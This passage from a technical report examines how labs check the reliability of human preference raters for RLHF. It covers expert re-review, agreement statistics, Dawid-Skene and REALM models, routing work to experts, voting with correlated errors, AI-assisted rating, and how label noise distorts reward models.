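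### Expert re-review and repeated questions

A vendor can also ask a specialist to redo a sample of a rater's finished labels. This checks the rater's actual work, and no one has to prepare questions in advance. In the invented project, re-reviewing a tenth of the 2,000 weekly comparisons would take 67 hours, a sixth of the physicians' time, when the project already had too few physicians.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe expert checking as the industry's usual method but argue that it works poorly for preferences, because careful people can disagree. In their model, a careless rater picks an answer at random, while a careful one prefers answer A with probability p, the share of careful people who prefer it. A careful rater and a careful expert therefore agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p is 95%, as it might be on a clear question of fact, they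 agree 90.5% of the time. If p is 70%, they agree only 58% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from a careless rater's 50%.

So expert review should work for checking the apixaban dose, but much less well for judging which of two sound explanations is friendlier. The reviewer's field also matters, because a second dermatologist might confirm the first one's mistake.

The paper proposes checking raters' consistency by repeating some comparisons. A rater who chooses at random will repeat the earlier choice half the time, and a careful rater should do so more often. The check requires no expert, which is an advantage when experts are scarce. But a rater who always prefers the longer answer would pass every time, and experts can fail on hard cases, as did the pathologists who saw the same biopsies twice. Repeated comparisons can therefore help find careless raters but are nearly useless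 for finding those working outside their expertise.

### Agreement between raters

When several people label the same comparison, the vendor can measure their agreement without an answer key. In NVIDIA's dataset, agreement was 0.894 for science and engineering tasks and 0.897 for code, measured with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the qualified raters nearly always agreed.

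However, Wang and colleagues calculated these agreement figures after cleaning the data. Raters scored each pair of answers from −3 to 3, depending on which they preferred and how strongly. Where a comparison had more than three raters, the team kept the three closest scores, then dropped the comparison if those were still more than two points apart. The team attributes the high kappa partly to this filtering, and also to strict recruitment and the removal of poor performers.

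Keeping only the three closest of five ratings can greatly inflate agreement. If five people choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three will always match, so the filter produces perfect agreement among people who know nothing. The effect is weaker on a six-point scale, and it disappears when a comparison has only three raters because none are dropped. But the published kappa still doesn't measure how often the raters agreed before filtering. The filter could also discard the one rater who knew the subject.

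For its 2022 paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic spot-checked crowdworkers' writing but did not filter the workers by agreement. Its researchers later found that they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Not filtering by agreement keeps raters who are right when others disagree, but it also keeps those who are careless or working outside their expertise.

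*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement statistics, recommends documenting raters' backgrounds because agreement is hard to interpret without them. For example, agreement among three cardiologists on a dose is much better evidence that the dose is right than agreement among three dermatologists who all preferred the tidier answer.

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. The papers frequently gave the raters' expertise and the amount of work, but often omitted their training, how the researchers resolved disagreements, and the agreement figures. Reporting improved over the period. The audit covers only academic papers, so it can't show what commercial labs record internally.

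When raters meet to settle disagreements, their agreement becomes harder to interpret. If the more forceful rater wins, as one GlobalLogic worker described, the matching labels reflect one person's opinion. A vendor that stores both original choices, not just the final label, can still see that the raters disagreed and check whether the same person keeps winning.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

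Statisticians have a more sophisticated way to use agreement. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the right answers and each rater's reliability together, from nothing but the labels:

1. Guess the right answer to each item, for instance by taking the most common label.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and count how often each rater gave each label when the right answer was A and when it was B. The result is the rater's error table.
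3. Estimate the answers again, giving more weight to raters with better error tables.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the error tables show that a cardiologist is right 90% of the time and two other raters are right 60% of the time. The cardiologist picks A and the others pick B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4,

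so the probability that A is right is 80%. A simple majority vote would have chosen B.

An error table can also reveal a rater's bias. Venanzi and colleagues give the example of volunteers sorting pictures of galaxies, some of whom call every object elliptical. With preference labels, A and B usually just mean the first and second answer shown, so the table reveals little except a habit of choosing the first one. A lab could also detect a bias toward length by relabelling the options as "the longer answer" and "the shorter answer". A rater who favours length would then make most of their mistakes when the shorter answer was right.

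The method depends on its initial labels being mostly right. Suppose two dermatologists always choose the longer answer, a cardiologist is always right, and the longer answer is better in half of 100 comparisons. The majority label is always the longer answer, so the method rates the dermatologists as right in all 100 comparisons and the cardiologist as right in only 50. The next round gives the dermatologists more weight, so repeating the steps makes the method more confident in the wrong answers.

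Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, found a similar failure in a simulation. Three simulated raters answered every question in a four-option science test. One was right 90% of the time and the other two 10%. A model trained on the Dawid-Skene labels scored 19.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while a model trained on all the raw labels scored 44.9%. This is a severe test because the bad raters did worse than guessing, but a group of raters who share a misconception can also do worse than guessing on the questions it affects.

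### When a good programmer judges medicine

Even when most raters are reliable, a single error table per person can hide work outside a rater's expertise. For example, a programmer who labels 76 of 80 coding comparisons and 11 of 20 medical ones correctly is 87% accurate overall but only 55% accurate on the medical ones.

| Field | Labels | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80 | 76 | 95% |
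| Medicine | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Both | 100 | 87 | 87% |

When the programmer and a physician who is right 80% of the time disagree about a medical answer, the method with one table for each rater gives more weight to the programmer's 87% accuracy and puts the physician's chance of being right at only 37%. Using a separate table for each field raises that chance to 77%.

*A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) describes methods that estimate a rater's expertise separately for each topic. But dividing the labels among fields leaves few in each. If the programmer gets 11 of 20 medical labels right, that is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 33% to 77%, so the vendor still couldn't tell whether the programmer is very poor at medicine or nearly as good as a physician. Someone also has to sort the tasks into fields, and "medicine" may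 be too broad if the rater knows dermatology but not cardiology.

Another approach lets a rater's accuracy vary from item to item. Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling annotator expertise*, assume that raters may know about different parts of a subject, so no rater is equally accurate across all of it. *Modeling Multiple Annotator Expertise in the Semi-Supervised Learning Scenario* (2012) reports the same pattern among medical experts, whose accuracy depended on the case.

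Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010), in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, show how a program can discover such differences from the labels. If people are looking for ducks in photographs, some may be good at telling ducks from geese and others at telling ducks from grebes. The model describes each image by a few numbers, x, and each rater by a matching set of weights, w, which express how much each feature affects that person's decision. The probability that the rater says "duck" is

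Φ(w · x − τ),

where w · x multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, τ is how much evidence the rater demands, and Φ is the normal curve used earlier for speed and accuracy.

For preference labels, one number could measure how much better written answer A is than answer B, and another how much better its medicine is. Suppose A is clumsily written but medically correct, with scores of −1 for writing and 1.5 for medicine, and τ is zero. A cardiologist with a weight of 0.3 for writing and 1 for medicine gets a total of 1.2 and chooses A 88% of the time. A dermatologist with weights of 1 and 0.1 gets −0.85 and chooses A 20% of the time. Over many comparisons, the model could separate raters who respond to the medicine from those who respond to the writing.

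Welinder and colleagues tested their method on 200 photographs of two similar birds, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, and it was more accurate than majority voting and the Dawid-Skene method. But they collected 40 labels for each photograph, and their simulations showed that a model with more features needs more data. A lab that buys one to five labels per comparison may not have enough. Labels alone also don't show which group of raters is right. If most raters respond to the writing, the model could treat good writing as a sign of correctness.

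### Expertise scores learned during training

REALM, the method that Ghiasvand and colleagues propose, needs only one label per item. It estimates raters' expertise while it trains the language model, using the formula

P(label) = β × P_model(label) + (1 − β) / K,

where P_model is the probability that the model gives to that label, K is the number of options and β is the rater's expertise score, from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means that the rater's labels follow the model's predictions, and a score of 0 means that they look like random guesses. If a rater keeps contradicting what the model has learned from everyone else, the score falls and that rater's labels have less influence on training.

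The team tested REALM on Wikipedia discussion comments that crowdworkers had labelled as personal attacks or not, using labels from the 150 workers who agreed most with the answer key and the 150 who agreed least. With one label per comment, REALM reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. With all the available labels, it reached 93.5%, compared with 91.6% for Dawid-Skene. Choosing the best and worst workers favours a method designed to detect differences between people. On a dataset from trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference.

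A version of REALM that scores each rater separately on each task fits the problem of mismatched expertise more closely. In a simulation with three sets of questions, each rater was right 90% of the time on one set and 10% of the time on the other two. The largest model scored 61.4% with REALM, 54.9% with ordinary training and 64.8% when trained on the correct answers. Outside their field, these raters again did worse than guessing, which probably makes them easier to spot than a dermatologist who is right 65% of the time. The method also needs each question labeled with the set it came from.

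Preference labels would be harder for REALM because they usually have only two options. On a two-option test, REALM gave raters who were right 90% of the time scores of only 0.28 to 0.44. It still ranked them above the bad raters, so a lab could use the scores to decide whose work to check first, but not to judge how accurate each rater is. Ghiasvand and colleagues did not test REALM on preference labels, and their largest model had 780 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

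### Checking raters against a model

The quickest check is to compare every label with a strong model's choice. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the raters'. Physicists who are right 85% of the time will agree with it on 78% of comparisons, while generalists who are right 65% of the time will agree with it on 62%. By the same calculation as for gold questions, the vendor needs about 47 ordinary comparisons to tell them apart. That takes 16 hours instead of 170 because every task now serves as a test.

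The advantage disappears where the model is weak. If the model is right only 60% of the time, physicians agree with it on 57% of comparisons and generalists on 53%, and telling the two groups apart takes about 950 comparisons. Labs often buy expert labels because their model does badly in a field. The model may also make the same mistakes as generalists, for example if both favor longer answers, and a physician who corrects the model could then look worse than a generalist who shares its mistakes. In the MultiPref data, AI judges agreed with crowdworkers more often than with experts.

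In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) use models to check the choices ordinary chatbot users make between two answers. They argue that hired raters may not know the topics people ask about, whereas users can judge answers to their own questions. Their claim about users is plausible for a programmer fixing a bug, but much less so for a patient asking about the blood thinner apixaban.

Nobody can insert gold questions into a private conversation, so Cai and Li have users choose between an answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model more often than careless ones do. If attentive users choose it 60% of the time and careless ones 50%, it takes about 150 choices to tell an attentive user from a careless one. Like repeated questions, this method measures attention rather than expertise, because someone who knows no medicine may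 still prefer the stronger model for its better writing.

### Raters who paste in AI answers

A rater who pastes each comparison into a chatbot and copies its verdict would agree with a model almost every time and so look excellent. The rater would also pass gold questions chosen because they were easy for a reward model. If several raters use the same chatbot, they will also agree with one another, and the Dawid-Skene method will rate them highly. Asking for written reasons doesn't help much, since the chatbot can write those too.

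NVIDIA's instructions banned AI tools but encouraged raters to check facts with a search engine. The ban is hard to follow when Google shows AI-written summaries with its search results. Wang and colleagues write that both vendors took "several measures" to stop raters from using language models. They do not describe the measures or say how many people the vendors caught, so the claim is an untested assurance from the vendors.

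A generalist with a good chatbot may well be more accurate than one without, but the lab believes it has bought an independent human opinion. If the chatbot shares a misconception with the model in training, the label can't correct it. The chatbot may also have written one of the answers being rated, and Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to rate its own answers higher.

The best test would be gold questions that specialists get right and current chatbots get wrong. These would expose raters who rely on a chatbot, as well as many who don't know the field. But they are slow to write and go out of date as models improve. The linguistics expert in The Information's report managed one or two a week with GPT-5, and at that rate a set of 25 would take 12 to 25 weeks. Choosing questions that models get wrong also tends to pick out those whose official answer is wrong, so a second specialist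 would have to check the set before anyone used it to dismiss a rater.

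## What extra labels, expert routing and AI assistance can repair

A vendor that can't hire more cardiologists can ask several generalists to judge each comparison and keep the answer most of them chose. This works well only if they make different mistakes.

### How votes cancel mistakes

Suppose an odd number of raters, n, judge the same comparison. Each picks the better answer with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right with probability

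P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where k is how many raters are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. Take three generalists who are each right 65% of the time. All three are right in 0.65³, or 27.5%, of comparisons, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.65² × 0.35, or 44.4%. Together that makes about 72%. Five generalists reach 76%, and it takes eleven to match one physician who is right 85% of the time.

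If a comparison takes anyone 20 minutes to judge, a physician at $180 an hour costs $60. Eleven generalists spend almost four hours on it in total, which costs about $59 at $16 an hour, GlobalLogic's starting rate for generalists, and more at any higher wage. So even when voting works perfectly, it saves scarce physician time but hardly any money.

Voting can also make labels worse. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding two raters to an odd-sized group reduces the majority's error rate only if each rater is wrong no more than half the time. Generalists who are right 65% of the time on average meet that condition overall, but they may be wrong more than half the time on some questions.

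### The fluent wrong answer

Suppose that in 30% of comparisons the worse answer is so fluent that generalists pick the better one only 30% of the time. In the other 70%, they are right 80% of the time. Their average accuracy is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 80% = 65%, so a vendor that measured only the average would notice nothing unusual.

| Generalists per comparison | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, 30% of comparisons misleading |
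|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 72% | 69% |
| 5 | 76% | 71% |
| 11 | 85% | 72% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 70% |

When some comparisons are misleading, accuracy peaks at just under 72% with nine raters, then falls towards 70%, because a large enough crowd gets every ordinary comparison right and every misleading one wrong. Voting removes random errors but makes systematic ones more consistent. In 100 comparisons, a single generalist makes 35 mistakes, 21 of them on misleading comparisons. A very large crowd makes 30, all favouring the fluent wrong answer.

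*In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) found something similar when crowdworkers labelled pictures that included wolves, foxes and toy dogs. In two of the tasks, the labels the researchers wanted probably went against the workers' intuition. Nine people labelled each picture, and on the ambiguous ones the majority was right less than half the time.

A formula from survey sampling shows how much a group's shared mistakes cost it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses it to calculate how many independent votes a panel is worth:

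effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is now the size of the panel and φ is the average correlation between two members' mistakes. In the example with misleading comparisons, φ is about 0.23. Eleven generalists are then worth about 3.3 independent ones, and no crowd, however large, is worth more than 1 / 0.23, or about 4.3.

Kohli tested nine language models on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had already answered each question, and their majority answer counted as correct. On the main dataset, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Their majority answer was right 72% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent voters would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes, including the Dawid-Skene method, closed at most 11% of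 that gap.

People did better, and Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth between four and six independent votes. But the estimate treats people as interchangeable, and the questions needed no specialist knowledge. Labels from ten dermatologists who were all unaware of the same dosing rule could easily be worth less.

### Where crowds matched experts

The best-known evidence in favour of crowds comes from *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), in which Snow, O'Connor and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to do five language tasks that experts had already done. They collected ten labels for each item. In one task, workers rated how much anger, fear or joy a newspaper headline expressed. On average, it took the combined ratings of four workers to agree with the experts as well as another expert did. The number was two for anger and nine for surprise, while for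 fear even ten workers were not enough.

In another task, workers decided whether "president" in a passage meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. Their majority label differed from the experts' label on one of 177 passages. The workers were right in that case, because the passage was about the Egyptian president and the experts had labeled him the head of a company.

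Spreading the work over many people may have helped too. For five of seven kinds of rating, a simple program trained on one crowd label per headline did better than one trained on a single expert's labels. Snow and colleagues suggest that every rater has a strong personal bias, and that a set of labels from many people dilutes it. Using many raters can't reduce a bias they all share.

Crowds have also matched specialists in medicine. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* (Duggan, Jin and colleagues, 2024), users of a phone app competed for small cash prizes by classifying lung ultrasound clips. They labelled each clip as having no B-lines (bright streaks that can indicate congestion), separate B-lines or merged B-lines. The crowd's label matched the consensus of six experts on 87.9% of 198 test clips, while the individual experts matched it on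 85.0% on average. This comparison favours the experts because each had voted on the consensus. The average expert matched the consensus of the other five on 80.8% of clips, and the crowd did so on 87.4%.

However, these users differed from ordinary generalists. The app showed them the correct answer after many clips, tracked their recent accuracy and ignored opinions from anyone below 80%. Of 426 users, 114 contributed to the final labels, and 53% of those had some medical experience. Seven opinions from this group came close to the crowd's best accuracy. Some of the paper's authors work for Centaur Labs, the company behind the app.

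The crowd didn't save much expert time on this dataset either. The six experts spent a total of about ten hours labelling the 393 clips used for training and testing. At the same pace, one expert could have labelled all 2,384 clips once in about ten hours. The crowd would save more expert time on a much larger collection, since the same training clips could serve for hundreds of thousands more clips.

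Crowd labels recently succeeded on a more subjective question, whether TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) first asked German speakers a single overall question, on which they barely agreed (a kappa of 0.175). The researchers then split it into two, asking whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. An expert who independently labelled 120 of the comments agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous.

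In all three studies, people either had the necessary knowledge already or could learn it quickly. Snow and colleagues chose their tasks because they were "natural and learnable". The ultrasound users repeatedly answered the same question, which had three possible answers, so feedback on one clip helped with the next. Teaching a crowd the apixaban rule would be just as easy, but the rule wouldn't help with the next comparisons, which might concern insulin or a drug interaction. *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, a similar study of skin images, warns that crowdsourcing may become less useful as medical tasks get more complex.

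### Sending experts the items that need them

If generalists do well on ordinary comparisons but badly on misleading ones, the vendor can reserve its physicians for the misleading ones. A physician who is right 85% of the time adds 55 percentage points of accuracy on a misleading comparison but only 5 on an ordinary one.

In the invented project, physicians have time for 1,200 of the 2,000 weekly comparisons. If the vendor picks those 1,200 at random and gives the rest to generalists, 460 labels are wrong. If it could send physicians all 600 misleading comparisons and 600 ordinary ones, generalists would label the other 800, all ordinary, and get 640 right. The total number of wrong labels would fall to 340, compared with 300 if physicians labeled everything. Good routing would therefore remove three quarters of the extra errors without adding any hours of work.

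The vendor can't tell in advance which comparisons are misleading, and disagreement among generalists is a poor clue. With three generalists per comparison, the vote would split on 63% of the misleading comparisons and 48% of the ordinary ones. Sending the comparisons with split votes to physicians would be only slightly better than choosing some at random. Of the unanimous votes, which physicians wouldn't review, 23% would be wrong.

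Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, found a similar problem in real data. Crowdworkers and medical experts had marked the patients, treatments and outcomes described in summaries of clinical trials. The researchers called a sentence difficult if the crowd's marks differed from the experts'. Difficulty was only weakly related to how much the crowdworkers disagreed with each other, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.34. (For most sentences there were no expert marks, so a model's predictions stood in for them.)

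They then trained a program to predict difficulty from the text alone. Its predictions were far from perfect, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.62. Even so, a model trained on the combined data did better when experts labelled the summaries predicted to be hardest than when they labelled a random selection.

In 2024, Miranda and colleagues applied routing to preference labels by predicting how well a reward model would perform after training on various mixtures of human and AI labels, then picking the most promising mixture. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), they tested the method on reward models and on choosing the best of several answers, but left open whether the benefit would carry over to training a policy. The newer paper trains a policy. It uses limited human feedback on selected comparisons, has an AI label the rest, and checks how well the result serves people with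 different preferences.

Other developers route expert work by topic. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) steered expert data collection for a family of legal, tax and news models towards subjects that their existing training data covered thinly. A lab can also choose which answers people compare. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that selecting informative pairs produced better annotations when the budget was tight.

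Hakimi and colleagues tried four standard methods of picking the most informative comments for people to label, and none reliably beat picking at random. The methods selected comments that the classifier was unsure about or that differed from those it had already seen, which aren't necessarily the comments that the available raters would get wrong.

Routing can also remove the experts it should keep. Liao and colleagues built a system that predicts which raters will be in the minority on an image and cancels their assignments. In simulations, it cut more than 35% of repeated labels and kept over 99.9% of the majority's answers. That is probably a good tradeoff for deciding whether a picture shows a pedestrian, but on a misleading medical comparison, the rater who knows the answer is the most likely to be in the minority.

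### Letting raters pass

Raters can do some of the routing themselves if the vendor lets them abstain. Suppose a generalist who is right 65% of the time knows the answer in 30% of comparisons and guesses in the other 70%, getting half of those right by luck. A majority vote of three such generalists is right 72% of the time. If they abstain instead of guessing, the vendor gets a correct answer whenever at least one of them knows it, which happens in 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, of comparisons. Even if the vendor tossed a coin for the remaining 34%, its labels would be right 83% of the time, nearly as often as a physician's.

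Sending those 34% to the physicians would work better. If three generalists looked at all 2,000 weekly comparisons first, about 690 would be left for the physicians, who have capacity for 1,200. The physicians would get about 100 of them wrong, and 95% of all the labels would be correct. This would take 2,000 hours of generalist work a week.

This assumes that the generalists know different things, notice when they don't know something, and admit it. Abstaining, like the skip button, removes guesses but leaves confident mistakes in place, because generalists who don't notice they are wrong won't abstain.

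If the vendor drops the items that labelers pass on, the dataset becomes cleaner but also easier. Yang and colleagues found that discarding the most difficult 4% to 6% of sentences slightly improved their model. But if every generalist passes on the chemotherapy questions and no specialist answers them, the lab gets no labels on chemotherapy.

Some projects drop every item on which their sources of labels disagree. To build a test of reward models for law, *LegalRewardBench* (2026) had annotators with legal training write grading criteria and a language model score answers against them. A person then checked each pair of answers, and the project kept only the pairs on which the person and the model agreed. This is a sensible way to make a reliable test, but it would be wasteful for training data because it discards the labels on which an expert corrects the model, which are the kind labs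 pay experts for.

### Fewer careful labels or more quick ones

A lab with a fixed budget can buy either 1,200 physician labels that take 20 minutes each or 2,400 that take ten. On the speed-accuracy curve used earlier, the 20-minute labels are 85% correct and the ten-minute labels 77%.

If the mistakes are random, the 2,400 quick labels are slightly more useful than the 1,200 careful ones. Random mistakes shrink the average difference between good and bad answers without reversing it. Labels that are right with probability p multiply this difference by 2p − 1. The number of labels needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so each label provides roughly as much information as (2p − 1)² perfect ones. By this measure, the careful labels are equivalent to about 590 perfect labels and the quick ones to about 700.

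The extra labels have to go to new comparisons, though. If three physicians split the 20 minutes on the same comparison, each gets just under seven. Each is then right about 73% of the time and their majority vote about 82% of the time, which is worse than one physician with the full 20 minutes.

The advantage of quick labels disappears if haste causes systematic mistakes, because the larger dataset then contains more examples of the same error. Quick labels are therefore a better choice for questions where a physician's first impression is usually right than for questions that require looking something up.

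Experiments with trained models don't settle whether label quality matters more than quantity, though one result appears to strongly favor quality. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to their starting data did not improve their reward model, while adding checked pairs did. A model trained on about 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of the full mixture, beat the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large.

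Hakimi and colleagues found the opposite for hate speech. They trained classifiers on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316, and on nearly 25,000 labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which cost $28. The larger set produced considerably better classifiers, but only when GPT-5.2 answered the same two questions as the people. The AI labels may also have been more accurate, since only one crowdworker had labelled each training comment, so the improvement may not be due to quantity alone.

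Neither experiment compared hurried experts with careful ones at the same cost. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for the related problem of dividing a fixed budget between correct answers and comparisons of AI outputs. The method's guarantees cover statistical estimates, not the quality of a trained chatbot.

### Better tools for the rater

A lab can help each rater work better instead of adding more raters. The Skywork team tested this by starting with a reward model that averaged 71.0 across a set of benchmarks and having the same annotators check three similar batches of preference pairs with different amounts of help.

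| What the annotators had | Reward model's average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and how to judge it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

In a separate test, having language models check pairs without human guidance added only 0.1 points. Showing them similar examples that people had already verified added 0.9. The project used this method to extend its human labels. People verified a small set, and language models used it as a guide to label more. The team also looked for new pairs similar to those the reward model still got wrong.

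The full protocol required annotators to check facts with a search engine and to have a language model run any code whose correctness was in question. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the decision themselves. This help should matter most on objective questions, where a search or a test can determine the answer. In the apixaban example, a written note to check the dose against the patient's age and weight would give a dermatologist the hint they lack.

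The three batches differed in quality by up to 0.6 points before anyone checked them, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators may only reflect that difference. The 3.2-point gain is much too large to explain that way, but some of it may come from people working longer on each pair, since searching and running code take time. Liu and colleagues measured the resulting reward model, which is only an indirect sign of how many labels were right.

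Another way to help is to collect more information from the same reading. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted the passages they liked and disliked in two answers, ticked reasons and then said which answer was better. This took 455 seconds per pair, about 9% longer than the 419 seconds needed just to choose the better answer. Most of the work is reading the answers, and by the time people have decided, they mostly know what bothered them.

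A language model then rewrote each disliked passage, and the text before and after each rewrite became a new training pair. In a comparison judged by four people, the model trained on these pairs had an Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for the model trained on ordinary preferences. A gap that size means the first model would win about 73% of the time. The test used only 40 prompts, and the uncertainty ranges from almost no difference to a very large one.

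Having experts highlight errors for a model to correct could show why they prefer an answer, which extra votes can't do. When a cardiologist prefers the short apixaban answer, the lab has to work out whether the reason was the dose or the brevity. If the cardiologist highlights "5 milligrams" and the model corrects only that, the two versions are equally long and polished, so the dose is the only difference to learn from. The experiment didn't test this use. Its annotators judged answers about reviews, news, encyclopaedia articles and research papers with the source document in front of them, so they could check most claims by reading, whereas a rater will highlight a wrong dose only if they already know it is wrong.

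### When raters follow the assistant

AI assistance can also replace the rater's judgement. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people tag excerpts from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Some worked alone, and others saw tags suggested by a language model. Five people tagged each excerpt.

Without suggestions, a majority of the five people chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87%. The share of GPT-4's tags that all five chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. The suggestions didn't save time, though people who saw them also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. On the main dataset, people with suggestions were more confident in their answers.

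Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against the human tags, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.47 against the tags of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the tags of people who had seen its suggestions. A lab that graded a model against labels influenced by the model's own suggestions would see higher agreement between raters, more confident raters and higher model scores, so it would have no reason to suspect a problem.

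These tags had no clearly correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show that people gave up right answers for wrong ones. The participants were crowdworkers, and a cardiologist would probably reject a bad suggestion about heart drugs more often than they would. A dermatologist knows much less about those drugs, and one who simply follows the suggestion gives the lab no independent opinion, like a rater who pastes in a chatbot's verdict. If eleven raters all rely on the same assistant and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.8, together they are worth about 1.2 independent votes.

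Using several AI assistants helps less than their number suggests, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) calculated that ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed.

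The Skywork annotators also worked with AI, and their labels improved. Much of their help came as guidance and evidence, such as what to check and what a search found, whereas the people tagging conversations saw finished answers. This difference plausibly explains the better result, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. A lab could test it cheaply by recording each rater's choice before and after showing the assistant's suggestion. On questions with known answers, it could count how often the suggestion corrected a mistake and how often it caused one.

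## When label errors bias a reward model

Some wrong labels get past every check and reach the reward model. Their effect depends mainly on whether the mistakes are random or consistently favour a certain kind of answer. Random mistakes make a reward model less confident, while systematic ones can make it score wrong answers above right ones.

### Random errors shrink the gaps

Let d = r(A) − r(B) be the true difference in reward between two answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters choose A with probability sigmoid(d). Now suppose that chance flips a share e of the labels, whatever the answers contain. A label can then favour A in two ways. Either the rater chose A and the label stayed as it was, with probability (1 − e) × sigmoid(d), or the rater chose B and the label flipped, with probability e × (1 − sigmoid(d)). Adding the two gives

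P(A labelled better) = e + (1 − 2e) × sigmoid(d).

With enough data, a reward model will match the probability P that a label favours response A over response B, so the reward gap it learns between them is ln(P / (1 − P)). If the true gap is 2, unflipped labels favour A 88% of the time. Flipping 20% of labels at random lowers that to 73% and the learned gap to 0.99.

| True gap | Learned gap, 20% flipped | Learned gap, 40% flipped |
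|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 0.39 |

The better answer stays ahead in every row because 1 − 2e is positive when e is below one half. The labels carry no information when e is exactly one half, and the order reverses when e is higher.

Label errors shrink large reward gaps the most. With 20% of labels flipped, no learned gap can exceed ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39, however bad the worse answer is. A dangerous mistake with a true gap of 4 then lowers an answer's learned reward by only a third more than a moderate mistake with a true gap of 2.

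Wang, Liu and colleagues start from the same formula in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026). They trained a reward model on a single artificial comparison with a clear right answer, flipping 20% of its labels in one run and 40% in another. The model's confidence in the right answer settled near 80% and 60%, as the formula predicts.

### How much random error a reward model can take

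Flip rates of 20% to 40% are plausible. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's public preference data are noisy. Anthropic's researchers disagreed with its crowdworkers at a similar rate, in 37% of cases. Neither figure is a true error rate, because the data has no answer key and some of the disagreement is a matter of taste.

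In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the results. They conclude that flipping has little effect until it reaches 30% to 40% of the labels. With 30% flipped, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 90% of their best accuracy. The predicted probabilities clustered around 0.5, so the flipped labels had mostly made the models less certain without changing which response they scored higher.

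In the worst case, a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's data kept only 79% of its best accuracy, which is more than a "little effect". If its best accuracy was 70%, it would have fallen to 55%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how label noise affects the policy. They trained a large reward model on human preferences and treated its labels as correct. They then corrupted a share of these labels, trained a smaller language model directly on them, and counted how often its answers beat those it gave before this training. When noise was below 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points.

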